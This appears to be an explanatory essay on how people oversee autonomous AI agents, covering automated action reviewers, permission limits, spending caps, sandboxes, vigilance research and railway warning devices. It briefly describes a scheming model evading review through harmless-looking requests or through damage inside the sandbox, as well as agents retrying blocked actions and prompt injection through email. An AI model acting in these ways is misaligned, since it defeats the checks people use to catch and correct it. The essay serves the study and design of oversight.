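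These limits stop an agent from trying variations of a blocked action until one gets through. However, an agent working overnight may reach its third block and do nothing until somebody wakes up. This is usually better than letting it keep trying, provided that it stops in a safe state.

Agents that delegate work to other agents need an extra check. A subordinate agent gets its instructions from the main agent, so every task looks like a request from the user to a classifier that watches only the subordinate. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subordinate's actions before the results go back to the main agent. An always-on agent that manages coding projects for its owner, as Voorhees's dot did, creates the same problem.

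### How the checks in Codex and Dots differ

The check in Codex covers fewer actions but has more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it runs only when the agent asks to do something that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as reaching a blocked website or editing files outside its permitted folders. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. This reviewer could find out where "abc123" came from. But it is also exposed to the agent's own account of events and to any hostile text the agent has picked up, both of which Anthropic chose to exclude.

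Codex stops the agent's current turn after the reviewer denies three actions in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer considers that approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. If a company and an employee set conflicting policies, the company's takes precedence.

OpenAI's Dots also pair a separate check with the owner's own rules. Those rules probably matter more than they would in a coding tool, because a general-purpose agent depends more on what its owner thinks to write down. Nearly every software team wants a rule against deleting shared work, so a coding tool's developer can supply one, but OpenAI can't write a default rule about which suppliers a particular factory must not annoy.

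People can also set the rules as numbers. Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper*, published in November 2026, describes a model called Decision-1 that estimates how likely an action is to exceed its scope, cause damage or result from prompt injection. Ordinary code compares these probabilities with fixed thresholds and allows, blocks or escalates the action. The probabilities are calibrated, so about one in ten actions rated at 10% should turn out to be bad.

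With calibrated probabilities, the manager can work out when an interruption is worthwhile. The right threshold for an automated check depends partly on how reliably the manager catches mistakes. Suppose answering an interruption costs $5 of the manager's time, and a wrongly cancelled order costs $1,000. If the manager always catches the mistake, any cancellation with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong is worth escalating. If the manager catches only half of the mistakes, the break-even point doubles to 1%.

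### Can a check catch mistakes that it would make itself?

The main objection is that the check may make the same mistakes as the agent. The Codex reviewer is a Codex agent, and auto mode uses one Claude model to judge another. Models with similar training may misread the same document in the same way. A check that misses one bad action in ten would let through a tenth of the agent's errors if the two made mistakes independently, but it could let through nearly all the errors that come from a shared misunderstanding.

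A check built like auto mode wouldn't receive the price list that the mailbox agent misread. It might still block the cancellations, because the manager had never authorised any. But if the manager had written "cancel anything that becomes overpriced", that instruction would seem to cover the cancellations, and the check couldn't detect that the agent had misread the prices. A check built like the Codex reviewer could read the list, but might misread it just as the agent did.

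Anthropic's own analysis of the classifier's misses gives some support to this worry. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without giving it permission to overwrite the shared history. In such cases, the classifier repeated the agent's mistake of interpreting the user's instructions too broadly. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

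Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make requests that look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

Defenders of automated checks reply that a check only needs to do better than the tired person it replaces. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while paid testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who was skipping every prompt, but arguably a step backwards for someone who was reviewing each action carefully. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

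The reply is persuasive for routine work, but an average catch rate doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A tired manager misses things more or less haphazardly, and another manager on another day may catch them, but an automated check that misreads a certain kind of instruction will tend to misread it every time, for every customer. One remedy is to add a second check that works differently, and it can be very simple. A few lines of ordinary code that hold any order whose price has changed tenfold overnight would have caught the price-list error.

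### The case for limiting what an agent can do

An automated check still has to detect a bad action before it runs. The alternative is to limit the agent's authority so that safety doesn't depend on a person or model noticing in time. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted inputs, autonomous action, the ability to install extensions and privileged access to the computer. An agent that reads a malicious email can do little harm if it has no access to anything valuable.

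Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a way to decide which agents need the tightest control, based on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering things between sessions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, uses these factors to argue for better monitoring, but they work equally well for deciding what to restrict. The paper classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and these actions account for most of what could go wrong in the supplier mailbox.

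Narrow permissions are the most basic restriction. The manager might let the agent read the whole mailbox but write only to existing suppliers, with no access to the bank account. Assured (2026), a British cybersecurity publication, recommends giving OpenClaw credentials that cover only particular tasks. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that its own coding agents can contact a list of approved websites, can't contact certain others, and need approval for any that are unfamiliar. Administrators set some of these limits so that employees can't override them.

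An isolated workspace, or sandbox, can limit the damage from mistakes that no one predicted, which a list of forbidden actions can't do. Anthropic still recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment when it launched the feature, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and an agent with network access, which a mailbox agent needs, is no longer fully isolated.

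Staging delays the effect of an agent's decision. The agent could save its replies as drafts, or queue them to go out at nine in the morning. It could cancel one order, wait for the supplier's answer, and then cancel the other thirteen. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a stricter arrangement for agents that companies build in ChatGPT, where actions that change data need a person's approval by default, though the agent's builder can change this. A queue with no approval step gives the manager time to catch a mistake, but if nobody checks it before nine, the bad emails still go out. Changes that the manager can reverse are safer because nobody has to catch the mistake before a deadline.

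Spending caps limit the loss directly if they apply to the total. A rule against cancelling any order worth more than $500 does not stop the agent from cancelling a hundred orders worth $400 each. A daily cap of $2,000 is better, but the price-list fault ran from eleven on Friday night until Monday morning. That period includes parts of four calendar days, so the agent could still cancel $8,000 worth of orders. If the cap were $5,000 and only the manager could reset it, the agent could cancel no more than that while the manager was away.

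Permissions can also expire unless someone renews them. Suppose the agent's authority to cancel orders lasts twelve hours, and the manager last renewed it at five on Friday afternoon. It would lapse at five on Saturday morning, so the fault could continue for six hours instead of 57. If the manager falls ill or forgets about the agent, the cancellations stop once the permission expires. Expiry does little against a fast fault, because the agent could send every cancellation within minutes. It therefore works best with a cap.

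To run persistent agents like OpenClaw, OpenAI combines sandboxing, automatic review, an identity for the agent and records of what it does. Combining these methods makes sense because a sandbox contains a command that the reviewer wrongly approved, and the reviewer may stop a harmful request to leave the sandbox.

### What limits cost

Limits make an agent less useful, often in the situations people wanted it for. If a supplier goes bankrupt on Saturday, an agent with a $5,000 cap may be unable to place the $20,000 order that would keep the factory running on Monday. After the first such weekend, the manager will be tempted to raise the cap, and nothing will prompt them to lower it again.

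Users of coding agents already loosen the agents' limits like this. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some system commands run without an approval prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A company can prevent this by having administrators set limits that employees can't change. But at a small factory, the purchasing manager is probably also the administrator and could still loosen the limits.

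Renewing permissions has a similar weakness, because a manager who gets a renewal request every twelve hours may soon approve it without looking at what the agent has been doing.

An agent can also do harm while staying within every limit. It can accept a bad price in a courteous email to an approved supplier, or lose goodwill, which a spending cap doesn't measure, by chasing the same person nine times in a week. Limits restrict only the kinds of damage that whoever set them thought to measure, and they don't detect damage as it happens.

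### The argument that some agents should not exist

If no limit can make an agent safe enough, the remaining option is not to use it. Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli argued for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and, higher still, how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond constraints that people set in advance.

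"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares the benefits and risks of agents at each level of autonomy, using values that people hope agents will serve, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. It concludes that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. For example, an agent needs access to personal information before it can act on it, and an agent with wider access can expose more. The paper's greatest concern is safety, since physical harm to people undermines everything else they might value. It does not oppose agents in general, and sees promise in systems that keep some control in human hands.

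Their argument is conceptual, so it depends on how one weighs the values. Risk can rise with autonomy without outweighing the benefit at the highest level of autonomy, and they offer no measurement that would settle whether it does. The boundary is also hard to apply, because Claude Code and Codex write and run new code, but usually within a sandbox or under a set of rules. OpenClaw with its default settings comes closer to what they want to prohibit. Read narrowly, the proposal is that nobody should run an agent without limits that the agent can't remove, which many security engineers would support. For the factory, it might mean never letting an agent renew contracts, however good its record with delivery dates.

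### When human oversight becomes an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that appointing an overseer can make a bad decision to deploy a system look responsible. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

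Green found two flaws in these policies. First, people generally can't do what the policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Second, the policies therefore give the public a false sense of security. A government agency or vendor can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final word, and nobody has to show that the algorithm was fit for use.

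In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence. The safeguard therefore depended on judges' ability to discount a score when they couldn't inspect how it was calculated.

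Green would instead put the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people could oversee it as proposed. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead. Green was writing about algorithms that advise officials, which at least leave the officials time to think. The first flaw is worse when an agent acts while its overseer is asleep.

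Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human overseer takes the blame after an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling. Early accounts attributed the accident to operator error, although the control room's design had helped mislead the operators.

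The purchasing manager could easily end up in the same position. If the agent's terms of use make the user responsible for its actions, and its log shows that the manager approved the message, the mistake will look like the manager's. The log won't show that this was the ninetieth approval of the day, or that the screen left out the price list.

### Why an institution still needs someone who can stop the system

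The reply to Green and Elish is that an institution without a capable overseer is no safer, because whoever writes the limits can't foresee everything. If an agent starts sending forty suppliers the same wrong delivery date, each email may pass the check and fall within the agent's permissions. Someone then has to be able to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

Mitchell and her co-authors support this with a historical example. In 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People checked the alert against other warning systems and recognised that it was false. They could do this because they had independent information and the authority to act on it, and being named an overseer does not guarantee either.

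Green and Elish can accept most of this reply. Green asks for evidence that the person can do the job, and Elish objects to holding people responsible for things they couldn't control. Given both points, an institution should still appoint someone with the power to stop the agent, but it should not count that appointment as proof that the agent was safe to deploy.

### Where the four views disagree

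Few people hold any of the four views in a pure form. Anthropic defends both monitoring and automated checks, and OpenAI combines its checks with sandboxes and approvals. The disagreement is over how much weight each method can bear, and it comes down to six questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Does attention last? Approving and watching both require it, for as long as the agent runs. If it fades within an hour, a person can be at most a small part of the protection.
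- Do repeated warnings keep working? This affects every view, because an escalation from an automated check and a request to renew a permission are also warnings that someone can learn to ignore.
- Who catches more bad actions, a person or an automated check? It also matters whether they catch the same ones, since a second reviewer adds little if it misses whatever the first one missed.
- Can people act in time? The case for watching and interrupting depends on this most heavily. Caps and expiring permissions are meant for situations in which the answer is no.
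- Where should the work stop for a human decision? Someone who would stop it before every irreversible step has to explain what to do when, as in a mailbox, nearly every step is irreversible.
- Do overseers keep their understanding of the work? People who handle only the exceptions get the hardest cases and little practice on ordinary ones, so the automated-check view could gradually weaken the people it relies on.

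## Can people keep watching for rare faults?

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. The crews were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book. The crews' job was a lot like reading an always-on agent's log, because almost everything they saw was harmless but the rare exception mattered a great deal.

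### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a plain white dial with a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, or about once in 150 movements, the pointer jumped two steps. Observers watched the dial for up to two hours and had to report each double jump.

Participants caught about 84% of the jumps in the first half hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Later experiments also found that most of the decline came early, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that at least half of the total decline usually occurs within the first 15 minutes.

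Mackworth then tried to prevent the decline. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that a half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. A telephone message after an hour, urging the observers to try harder, also improved it sharply. But telling them that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals made no difference. Since that warning didn't help, the telephone message may have worked because it interrupted the task.

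The size of the loss varies with the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Logs are mostly stationary text, so Mackworth's results with a moving pointer may overstate the loss for people reading logs.

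### Failing to see a fault and declining to report it

Suppose the purchasing manager catches fewer of the mailbox agent's mistakes in the second hour than in the first. The manager may have become worse at telling bad emails from good ones, or more reluctant to call an email bad. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities.

In this theory, every email arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty emails arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some faulty emails look fine and some good ones look odd. The manager flags anything above a certain level of suspicion, which is called the *response criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

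d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty emails that the manager flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good emails that he or she flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A common measure of the criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which gets larger as the manager becomes more reluctant to flag emails.

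In this invented example, the hit rate falls from 84% to 70% for three different reasons:

| The manager's state | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 5% | 2.64 | 0.33 |
| More reluctant to flag emails | 70% | 1.7% | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| Worse at telling emails apart | 70% | 12% | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| Not looking one-sixth of the time | 70% | 4.2% | 2.26 | 0.60 |

Someone who counted only the missed faults couldn't tell whether a manager had become reluctant to flag emails or worse at telling faulty emails from sound ones. A reluctant manager could recover the lost hits by flagging more emails. A manager who had become worse at spotting the difference could also recover them this way, but would raise even more false alarms, and would benefit more from a rest or a clearer display.

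In the last row, the manager spots faults as well as ever when looking, but sometimes isn't looking. These lapses make sensitivity appear lower and the criterion appear stricter, although neither has changed. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, warn that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a real drop in sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion.

### Why very rare faults are easy to miss

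A strict criterion can be perfectly rational. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best one, which depends on how common faults are and what each kind of error costs. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it reduces to:

β = (probability of a good email ÷ probability of a faulty one) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The manager should flag an email only if its appearance is at least β times as likely for a faulty email as for a good one. Suppose a false alarm costs $5 of the manager's time and a missed fault costs $1,000. If one email in 200 is faulty, β is about 1. If one in 2,000 is faulty, β is about 10, so the manager should require much stronger evidence.

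Using the best criterion, a fresh manager with a sensitivity of 2.64 would catch 91% of the faults in the first case but only 67% in the second. The manager in this calculation is never tired or distracted. As an agent improves and its faults become rarer, even an ideal overseer would miss a larger share of them.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

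Expectations can also make the criterion stricter during a watch. People often expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Gawron describes a possible vicious circle in which a cautious observer misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still. A manager who never discovers the errors they missed has no evidence to correct that underestimate.

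### Which tasks reduce sensitivity

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. According to Klein and Feltmate's summary, sensitivity fell in the large majority of conditions. The average fall was 0.73 and the median 0.55, measured as the change from the first period to the last divided by the experiment's random variation.

Until then, many researchers had expected sensitivity to fall only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. See and colleagues found that it also fell under other conditions. How much it fell depended on whether people compared things from memory or side by side, whether they were judging a physical quality such as brightness or a symbol such as a digit, and how fast the events came.

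The predicted loss of sensitivity rose from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest when people judged brightness and similar qualities from memory, and to about 0.5 when they compared symbols side by side. The loss shrank slightly as the pace increased when people compared brightness and similar qualities side by side or judged symbols from memory. An agent's log consists of symbols, so slowing it down should help most when the old and new prices appear next to each other. If the manager has to remember the old price, the meta-analysis gives no reason to expect a slower log to protect sensitivity.

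Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity is an artefact. In many experiments people raise almost no false alarms, so when they become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms, already near zero, can't fall much further. The formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that didn't occur. To test this, the researchers had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and added some other animals as decoys, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and decoys, sensitivity no longer fell, but people still became more cautious.

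Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but don't rule out sensitivity loss entirely. They cite a 2021 experiment in which McCarley and Yamani found lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses together. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data, they found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. The dispute continues, and Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) titled a conference poster *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. On all these accounts, people detect fewer signals over time, but the best remedy is still uncertain.

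### Exhausted minds and wandering minds

People who have done vigilance tasks rate them as a heavy mental burden. Grier and colleagues (2003) describe how these ratings changed the earlier view among psychologists that people became drowsy on watch because they had too little to do. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the ratings are generally higher than those for mental arithmetic. In one experiment, reported fatigue rose by 120% during a 40-minute watch, and other studies found raised levels of stress hormones. According to the resource account, close attention uses up a limited mental capacity faster than people can restore it.

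The rival explanation is that people briefly stop paying attention and think about something else. Results from a series of simulated radar experiments at the US Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, fit this explanation. Average response times rose late in the session mainly because a few responses became very slow, which suggests occasional lapses more than a steady dulling of the senses.

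The exhaustion account implies that designers should make watching less demanding, while the boredom account implies that they should give people more to do. Experiments with more complicated displays haven't settled which account is right. People who monitored three displays at once got worse almost from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout.

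Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case. The two accounts are also compatible, since concentrating on something dull takes effort, and people may let their minds wander when they can no longer keep it up.

### How air traffic controllers perform

An air traffic controller's screen is closer to what an agent's overseer sees than Mackworth's clock is. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) tested 16 controllers who averaged more than ten years' field experience. Each watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours and had to press a button when one showed an altitude outside the permitted range. These altitude faults occurred ten times every half hour.

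The controllers missed only 2 of 640 signals. They were faster and missed fewer signals than a comparison group of students, so experience seems to have helped. But the controllers slowed down in the last half hour about as much as the students did. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that 90 minutes might be the longest people can keep their attention steady on a task like this.

The controllers missed few faults partly because each faulty altitude stayed on the screen for 60 seconds. A controller whose attention lapsed for ten seconds could still catch it. A brief lapse does much more harm if an agent is about to send an email that nobody can retract.

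Seven years later, Thackray and Touchstone added a computer aid and tested 40 students without air traffic training (*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 1989). The sessions again lasted two hours and used 16 aircraft. Some signals were obvious, such as three Xs in place of an altitude. Others required the students to notice that two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. Half of the students had the aid, which pointed out most of these pairs but missed two real conflicts, one early in the session and one near the end. The researchers had warned them that the aid would miss a few.

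Students with the aid took an average of 28 seconds to notice the first conflict it missed, while students without it took 14 seconds. For a conflict near the end, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily have been chance. Everyone found the early conflict, but only 15 of the 20 students with the aid and 16 of the 20 without it found the late one.

Thackray and Touchstone expected the aid to make people complacent, especially towards the end, but concluded that their results didn't support this. The slow response to the first failure is still a warning, because the students with the aid had relied on it for only about a quarter of an hour. The experiment also had only two failures per person, too few to detect a modest difference in misses. In both groups, the subtle conflicts became harder to catch, but nobody ever missed an obvious row of Xs. A manager would probably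 keep catching hundredfold price changes more reliably if the log marked them as plainly as the Xs than if the manager had to compare figures.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, found that professional controllers were better at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they directed the aircraft themselves than when they monitored aircraft that chose their own routes. A person who hands a task to an AI agent also moves from directing the work to monitoring it.

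### Evidence from people at work

Laboratory sessions differ from real shifts, but similar declines appear in other occupations. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review that found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding tasks. Lifeguards' performance declined after as little as five minutes of continuous watching. Experience affected the size of the decline but didn't prevent it.

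Sharpe and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the large effects in that review that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. The statistic they quote, partial eta squared, leaves out variation from other sources, such as lasting differences between people. Their case for a real decline doesn't depend on that conclusion, because the same pattern appears in very different jobs.

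The rules on air traffic controllers' hours allow longer spells on duty than this research would suggest. Britain's Scheme for the Regulation of Air Traffic Controllers' Hours normally limits operational duty to two hours, and controllers must have breaks totalling at least 30 minutes during or after that period. European Union rules require each air traffic control provider to set its own maximum time without a break.

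Two hours is half an hour longer than Thackray and Touchstone's controllers worked before they slowed down. The British scheme also allows up to four hours where traffic is light and intermittent, followed by a longer break. This makes sense if the danger is overwork, but attention tends to fade during long, quiet watches, and the rule could leave a controller watching a nearly empty screen for twice as long. Sharpe and colleagues report that their field has no agreed limit on continuous monitoring based on the vigilance research, so the limits in use are better evidence of what employers and regulators consider workable than of how long attention lasts.

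### When the automation is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured automation complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed.

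In one experiment, the automation's reliability stayed the same throughout for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with consistent automation were substantially worse at catching its failures. The consistency seems to have led them to stop checking, even when the automation was mediocre.

When the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught the failures very well, whether or not the reliability varied. This may explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little complacency, since their students also had only one job. The purchasing manager is in a more dangerous position because they have a full day's work besides checking the agent.

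A developer could vary what the overseer has to do, for example by having the agent occasionally hand back an ordinary task. This could help keep the overseer alert, as more frequent faults would, without making the agent less reliable.

### Is the decline a product of dull experiments?

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that researchers have partly created the decline in vigilance they study. People can watch things they care about for a long time, but their performance falls in the laboratory, where they stare at a meaningless display because somebody told them to. Hancock calls the decline "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment, and blames the design of the task more than any defect in human attention.

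Some of the evidence supports this. The controllers in 1982 rated their simulated radar task as very monotonous, more so than the students did. Thackray and Touchstone (1988), in *An evaluation of the effects of high visual taskload*, note that real monitoring also involves interpreting what a signal means, choosing a response and judging the result. Teichner complained that most experiments gave people very little practice, and that few established how well those people could detect the signals when fresh. In one study, Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise a target automatically, and their performance then stayed steady for the whole watch.

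The decline also occurs outside psychology laboratories, which limits the objection. Wartime radar crews were missing signals before Mackworth built his clock, even though lives depended on detecting them. Soldiers watching a realistic scene for enemy figures also became slower to spot them over three hours of simulated sentry duty. The size of the decline, however, depends heavily on the task.

If Hancock is right that people's attention declines because others have designed dull tasks for them, then reading hundreds of an agent's routine emails to catch one bad one is likely to cause that decline.

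### What breaks, colleagues and planted faults achieve

Breaks have the best evidence behind them. In Mackworth's figures, an observer who watched for two hours without a break caught about 76% of the signals. If two people had alternated every half hour and each had caught 84% on every turn, the rate for a fresh observer, they would have missed about a third fewer. Much shorter breaks may also help. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses.

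Rotation should work for the same reason, provided that the next task is of a different kind. A manager who switches from the mailbox agent's log to the freight agent's log is still watching for rare faults. Each handover also takes effort that these experiments didn't measure, because the new person has to find out what the agent has been doing.

Having two people watch at once does not always improve detection. If each missed a quarter of the faults independently, together they would miss only about 6%. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that teams did better than a single observer in several experiments, no better in another, and worse in at least one. In one study, a companion improved the observer's performance only if the companion could see how well the observer was doing, so being accountable to someone may matter more than having company.

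Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting faults to test the overseer, and this should also make the overseer less reluctant to flag things. Baddeley and Colquhoun found in 1969 that when signals were more common, people caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. In a 2007 follow-up to the experiments with tools in cluttered images, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted searches for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and volunteers learned whether they had been right. When targets became rare again, the volunteers remained more willing to report seeing one.

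Planting faults can cause enough extra false alarms to outweigh the benefit of catching more real faults. Suppose one email in 2,000 is faulty, and the factory plants enough faults to raise the total to one in 200. If the manager adjusts fully to the higher rate, the catch rate for real faults rises from 67% to 91%, but false alarms rise from about 14 to 93 in every thousand good emails. At $5 each, the extra false alarms cost about $395 per thousand emails. The extra catches save only about $117 if a miss costs $1,000, but they save about $1,170 if a miss costs $10,000, which makes planting faults clearly worthwhile.

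Overseers who get feedback after each planted fault also learn what they missed, which they may never find out in ordinary work. Gawron lists this kind of feedback and regular exposure to sample signals among the measures that reduce the decline, but considers both hard to put into practice. People can also learn to ignore real signals if they see too many false ones.

### From radar screens to agent logs

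The reasons for limiting continuous watching apply fairly directly to overseeing agents. A manager who has to follow a log live should do so in sessions of about half an hour, with real breaks between them. For work that can wait, a short review at a set time makes more sense than keeping the log open all day, provided the agent holds its consequential emails until the review.

The findings on complacency probably apply here too, since a good agent is consistently reliable and its owner usually has other work. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth argues that people overseeing AI can have too much to check and too little to keep them alert, sometimes on the same day. Hallsworth cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those with a high degree of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The survey didn't measure how many errors they missed.

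The exact catch rates don't apply to overseeing agents. Mackworth's observers knew what a double jump looked like, and the students knew to look for matching altitudes. An agent's overseer often doesn't know what to look for, which could make the task much harder than the experiments suggest. But log entries remain available, so an overseer who looks away for a minute can go back and read what they missed.

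Researchers have barely begun to test these differences. Sharpe and colleagues call for studies of people who supervise AI systems in realistic conditions, including comparisons of rotation with training to concentrate for longer. They also note that when several people and an automated check watch the same system, each person may assume that somebody else, or the software, will catch the fault, a problem that a lone observer watching a clock did not have.

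## Do repeated warnings keep working?

People cannot stay alert to rare faults for long, so a machine can require a response from them at intervals and stop if none comes. Railways have used this method for about a century, and chemical plants do something similar with alarms that operators have to acknowledge. An approval prompt from an AI agent also requires a response, and experience in these older industries shows what happens after people have answered thousands of such prompts.

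### A pedal that a collapsed driver could hold down

The simplest device is the dead man's handle, or a pedal that does the same job. The driver holds it in position while the train is moving. Letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes, so the train stops even if nobody notices that the driver has collapsed. Holding the device takes almost no attention, but anything else that keeps up the pressure will also keep the train running.

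On 31 January 2003, a train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station, accelerated at full power and overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the report of the official safety investigation, the driver very probably became incapacitated shortly after leaving the station.

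The train's dead man's pedal worked normally when investigators tested it afterwards. The driver had to hold it in a middle position, and too much or too little pressure would apply the emergency brake. On the trains that investigators measured, drivers needed 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal but much less to hold it, because it released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The driver weighed about 118 kg. When police volunteers of the same build pretended to be unconscious in a simulator, the weight of their legs was enough to hold the pedal in place.

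The railway had known about this since the trains entered service. In November 1988 an instructor reported that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer at first couldn't reproduce the problem, but accepted in 1991 that it could theoretically happen with a driver heavier than 115 kg. Twelve years later, the investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the pedal safer.

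Regular testing hadn't exposed the fault. Drivers checked the pedal every day, and maintenance staff checked it every 90 days, apparently by pressing it until a light came on. These checks showed that a healthy person could operate the pedal, but not that it would release under an unconscious driver's legs.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging the stick of a red flag against it. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 other carriages they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. Similarly, the Codex users who gave standing permission to every Python command had stopped a safeguard from interrupting them, even though it still appeared to be on.

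Neither of the railway's two safeguards against a collapsed driver stopped the train. The second was the guard at the other end of the train, who could have applied the emergency brake. But guards' training didn't cover how to recognise a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge a driver about anything.

### Devices that ask for a fresh response

A vigilance device addresses the pedal's weakness by requiring a new action from time to time. Typically, if the driver does nothing for a set time, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds, and finally the brakes apply. The driver can restart the timer by responding before the brakes apply. On British main-line trains, the warning comes after about 60 seconds, and the driver then has five seconds to respond. A driver who falls asleep just after a reset could travel for about 65 seconds before the brakes apply, which is more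 than two miles at 125 mph.

The train that crashed at Waterfall had no vigilance device. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the last signal the train passed before the crash. A study for the public inquiry concluded that the type of device already fitted to some other trains in the state would have braked the train in time. The NSW Ministry of Transport still warned against relying on the device alone, because on another stretch of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before the device's shortest cycle had finished.

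Designers could shorten the cycle, but drivers would then have to respond more often. To reduce this burden, many devices count ordinary driving actions as responses, so a driver who has just moved the throttle doesn't also have to press a button. This makes the device a weaker test of whether the driver is still engaged. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, where the device is called an alerter, found that some inputs reset the timer without showing that the driver was engaged.

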